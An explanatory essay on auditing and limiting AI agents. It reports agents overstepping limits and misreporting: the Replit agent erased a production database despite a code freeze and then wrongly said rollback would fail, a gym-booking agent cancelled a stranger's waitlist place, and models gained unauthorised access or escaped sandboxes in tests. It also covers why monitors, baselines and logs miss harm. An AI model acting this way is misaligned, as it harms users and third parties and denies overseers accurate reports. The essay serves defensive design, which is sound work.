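In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online service for writing and hosting software. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but the agent ran a command that erased the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then told him a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

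The agent had permission to delete data in the production database, and the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. That text was clear, so the agent's error was more a failure to follow the request than a misreading of it. Ambiguous requests can lead to similar damage. If a clerk tells an accounts-payable agent to "clear" a supplier's old invoices, the agent might pay them, delete them or mark them as settled.

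With a separate development database, the command would have erased only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced this separation, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Withdrawing the agent's write access at the start of the freeze would also have prevented the loss. An alert would have come too late.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Andrew Bird had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to book gym classes. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Bird, who was fourth on one waiting list, asked whether the agent could move him to the top, it cancelled the place of the person who was first.

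According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's API checked whose account a caller was using when they made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when they cancelled a reservation. The agent could therefore remove a stranger but could not put them back when Bird told it to undo the change. This flaw is an example of broken object level authorisation, the top entry on OWASP's list of API security risks.

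Bird's account was genuine, and the API accepted the request. But the gym would not have wanted one member to cancel another's place, and Bird had not explicitly approved the cancellation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

Accounts differ on how much Bird invited the cancellation. The Next Web reports that it happened before he asked his question, as part of the agent's own testing, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it happened afterward. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the question itself invited a workaround, because no legitimate feature could have moved Bird to first place.

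TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the behaviour recurred when the security company Aikido re-created the booking system with invented users. The agent bypassed the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another user's reservation in two. With so few runs, the true rate of cancellations could be from about 3% to 56%.

The gym's software provider could have prevented the harm with one ownership check. Bird couldn't add that check, but he could have given the agent a tool that cancelled only his own bookings, or required his approval for anything that affected another person. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now tells agents in every prompt to use only the options open to an ordinary user. That control is weaker because, like Lemkin's freeze, it relies on the model to follow an instruction. Companies whose agents use suppliers' websites can't fix flaws in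 those sites either.

### A fraud in harmless steps

The accounts-payable agent may update a supplier's contact details but not its bank account. Clerks confirm a new bank account by calling the phone number that was on file before the request arrived. A patient thief could exploit both rules:

1. On 12 October, an email that seems to come from a paper supplier gives a new phone number. The agent updates the record, as its task allows.
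2. On 4 December, another email gives a new bank account. The enforcement point holds the change for a clerk.
3. The clerk calls the number on file, which has been there for almost eight weeks. The thief answers and confirms the change.
4. The clerk enters the new account, and the agent schedules the next payment to it.

No single call breaks a rule, and the clerk follows the procedure. The company needs a rule that connects the two changes. For example, if a supplier's contact details changed in the 90 days before a bank change, the clerk must phone the number in the signed contract. With two bank changes a day, and recent contact changes at one supplier in ten, this would add about one check a week.

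An agent can carry out a harmful sequence of actions even when nobody has stolen its credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may combine tools in ways nobody anticipated and turn minor errors into major ones.

Some agents also seek access that nobody gave them. But in November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

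### What a useful log holds

To investigate the phone-number fraud, the company has to connect a payment in December with an email in October. The entry below, with invented details, would make that possible.

| Field | Entry for the first change | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Person | J. Marsh | Whom to ask about the purpose of the task |
| Agent | ap-invoices-uk, run 71, with its model and instruction versions | Which other runs might have the same fault |
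| Request | "Process today's invoices", word for word | Whether the change was part of the task |
| Content that influenced the choice | Email 23, from an outside address | Where the new number came from |
| Action | Replace the phone number in supplier record 88, with the old and new values | What to restore |
| Result | Supplier server confirmed the change at 10:42 | Whether the change took effect |

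The exact request may also matter in court. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer whom The Next Web quotes on the gym case, says software can't be liable because it is not a legal person. Liability would depend partly on what the user authorised and which risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated.

The content field is the hardest to fill in. The surrounding program can record everything the model received before it chose an action, but not which part caused the choice. An investigator can get some evidence by repeating the run in a sandbox, several times with the email and several times without it, because an agent may act differently each time.

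The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a log. Bird's agent accurately reported that it couldn't restore the stranger's place, but Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback. Ordinary code should therefore write the log and record the result returned by the system that carried out the action.

Logs can also miss harm caused by an agent's failure to act. Suppose Marsh asks the agent to report every invoice without an order number, and it skips three. The log shows no action for those three, so it also has to list the duties that remain open. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a coding benchmark in which unfulfilled duties outnumbered forbidden actions. Standard models that reviewed the coding and terminal runs found at most 49% of the violations.

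### Why service-account baselines fit agents poorly

Security teams often compare a service account's activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for that account. This works well for a payroll script, which repeats the same steps every month. If the script starts reading purchase orders, someone should investigate.

An agent has no fixed program to analyse, and Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as in effect creating many programs as it works. An unfamiliar sequence of calls may be an attack, or it may be the agent dealing with an invoice that has no order number. If 5% of the 400 daily invoices need an unusual sequence, checking against a baseline will raise 20 false alarms a day for this agent alone. The check can also miss fraud, because paying a forged invoice can take exactly the same steps as paying an honest one. The baseline also goes out of date whenever the company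 changes the model or the instructions.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still recommend behavioural baselines as one of several ways to detect anomalies, but give no test results for them. A baseline of what the agent changes is probably more useful than a baseline of the steps it takes. If the agent normally changes three phone numbers a day and one day changes 40, someone should investigate, even if each step looked normal. But this would not reveal the thief in the example, who needed only one change.

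### Auditing agents that run for a long time

Long tasks create a further problem because the agent's software keeps moving and rewriting information. Suppose Marsh tells the agent in the morning not to pay the paper supplier until they have spoken. By the afternoon the conversation is too long for the model, so the software replaces the older part with a summary that omits this instruction, and the agent pays the supplier. A log of tool calls records the permitted payment but not the loss of the instruction.

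Such losses seem to be common. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. Extracting the constraints first and storing them separately preserved most of them.

Shah and Kathrotia propose creating a record each time information moves, for example when the agent reads a web page, shortens a conversation, saves a memory or gives work to a sub-agent. Each record identifies what went in, what came out, where the information came from and which approval applied. It also includes a hash of the previous record, which makes later tampering detectable.

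They tested the idea on 240 simulated runs. Half contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a lost constraint or the reuse of an old approval.

| Records kept | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Movements of information, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
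| The same, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours the new records, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to capture those kinds of fault. It is stronger evidence that tool-call logs omit important information than that a company would detect 98% of its own failures. There were no false alarms in 120 fault-free runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2.5%.

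The records need little storage or computing time. Each takes about 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand records needs about half a megabyte, and ordinary code writes most of them in less than 25 microseconds each. Checks by a model need more computing, and the full text the records refer to needs more storage. Agents that work from screenshots may need hundreds of megabytes or more per run. The stored text can also contain bank details and personal data, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

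### Limiting the combined effect of allowed actions

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two histories that a system should check before each call. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. In the phone-number fraud, the history of authority shows no problem, but the history of information would show that the number the clerk is about to call came from an outside email.

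A label such as "from an email on 12 October, unconfirmed" could warn the clerk about the number. The label has to stay attached when the agent copies the number into the supplier database, but current systems often lose such information. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48, merging older memories kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how it could be used. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

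Labels can also spread too far. If a summary combines 50 trusted messages with one outside email, a cautious system marks the whole summary as untrusted, and the agent may be unable to use any of it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

Another approach is to check the whole sequence of actions against rules such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". In a study that replayed existing agent logs, general rules of this kind caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the accounts-payable agent would trigger about 117 false alarms from 400 invoices. The study's logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so the checker often couldn't tell whether an agent had followed a rule.

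The system also needs to count how often an agent uses each approval, so that a retry after a crash doesn't repeat a payment. It has to store this count outside the conversation, because otherwise restoring an earlier version of the conversation would reset the count.

All these rules catch only dangerous combinations that someone has thought of in advance. Shah and Kathrotia note that a fixed set of rules catches a high share of attacks only when failures follow a few recurring patterns.

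### The alert problem

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 1,000 | About 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | About 1,009 | About 98,991 | 100,000 |

Only one alert in 112 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes 84 hours a day, full-time work for about 11 people. The reviewers would probably soon start dismissing alerts without reading them, as people do with approval requests.

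A more sensitive detector hardly helps, since catching all ten harmful actions instead of nine adds one real alert while the thousand false ones remain. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the total falls to about 109 alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

The company can also apply the detector only to actions where mistakes could do serious damage. Suppose 2,000 of the daily actions are payments or other changes that are hard to reverse, and all ten harmful actions are among them. With the same error rates, the detector raises 9 real alerts and about 20 false ones, which one person can review in under two and a half hours. The detector would miss any harm among the other 98,000 actions, so the company has to choose the 2,000 carefully.

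A second automated check can reduce the number of alerts further. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' work. In four known incidents, the models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and the company was looking for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9%. Reviewing each for five minutes would take one person more than 400 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

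Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that a search missed no others. Even a search that misses half of all such incidents has a 6% chance of finding all four. An earlier, narrower search missed one of them because it left out some relevant records. Adding a second check also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, if one model classifies a forged invoice as genuine, another may do the same.

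### Reversing, delaying and capping actions

Detection limits harm only if someone can still act on the alert. Suppose the ten harmful actions are payments of £4,000 each to bank accounts that the company has recently changed, and the bank can recover half of any payment that the company reports after sending it. The table compares several controls, assuming that reviewers recognise every real alert.

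| Control | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|
| None | £40,000 |
| Detection after payment | £22,000 |
| One-day delay, with detection before payment | £4,000 |
| £500 limit on each payment to a changed account, without detection | £5,000 |
| Delay, detection and limit together | £500 |

The figure for the limit assumes that thieves know about it and ask for £500 each time. Even so, a simple limit does almost as well as a delay with a good detector, and nobody has to review alerts. But larger payments to honest suppliers with new accounts have to wait for a clerk.

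Delaying a payment does little harm when the invoice isn't due for 30 days, but a delay is useless for an agent that has to answer customers immediately. A delay also only helps if a person or program checks the action before the delay ends. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which holding an agent's external actions until they were validated reduced irreversible mistakes.

Limits should cover the effects of an agent's actions as well as the number of calls it makes. Lemkin's agent could erase a database with one command, so a limit of 100 deleted records, enforced by the database, would have helped where a limit of 100 calls an hour would not.

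Being able to undo an agent's actions matters most for data. The Replit and gym cases differed in whether the users could restore what the agent had removed, not in how fast they noticed. A company can keep deleted records for 30 days and copy the database before any large change. But restoring a copy made at noon also erases legitimate changes made that afternoon, and it can't recall a message that someone has already read.

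The agent's software must be restored to its earlier state too. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the server running the model kept temporary data from steps the system had supposedly undone. This data changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding it fixed all 25.

People affected by a change can often judge it better than any detector. When a supplier's phone number changes, the company can send a notice to the old number and keep using that number to confirm bank details for 90 days. The real supplier would then know someone had changed its record, and the clerk's call on 4 December would reach the supplier instead of the thief. The gym's software could similarly have notified the person at the top of the waiting list and held the place for a day.
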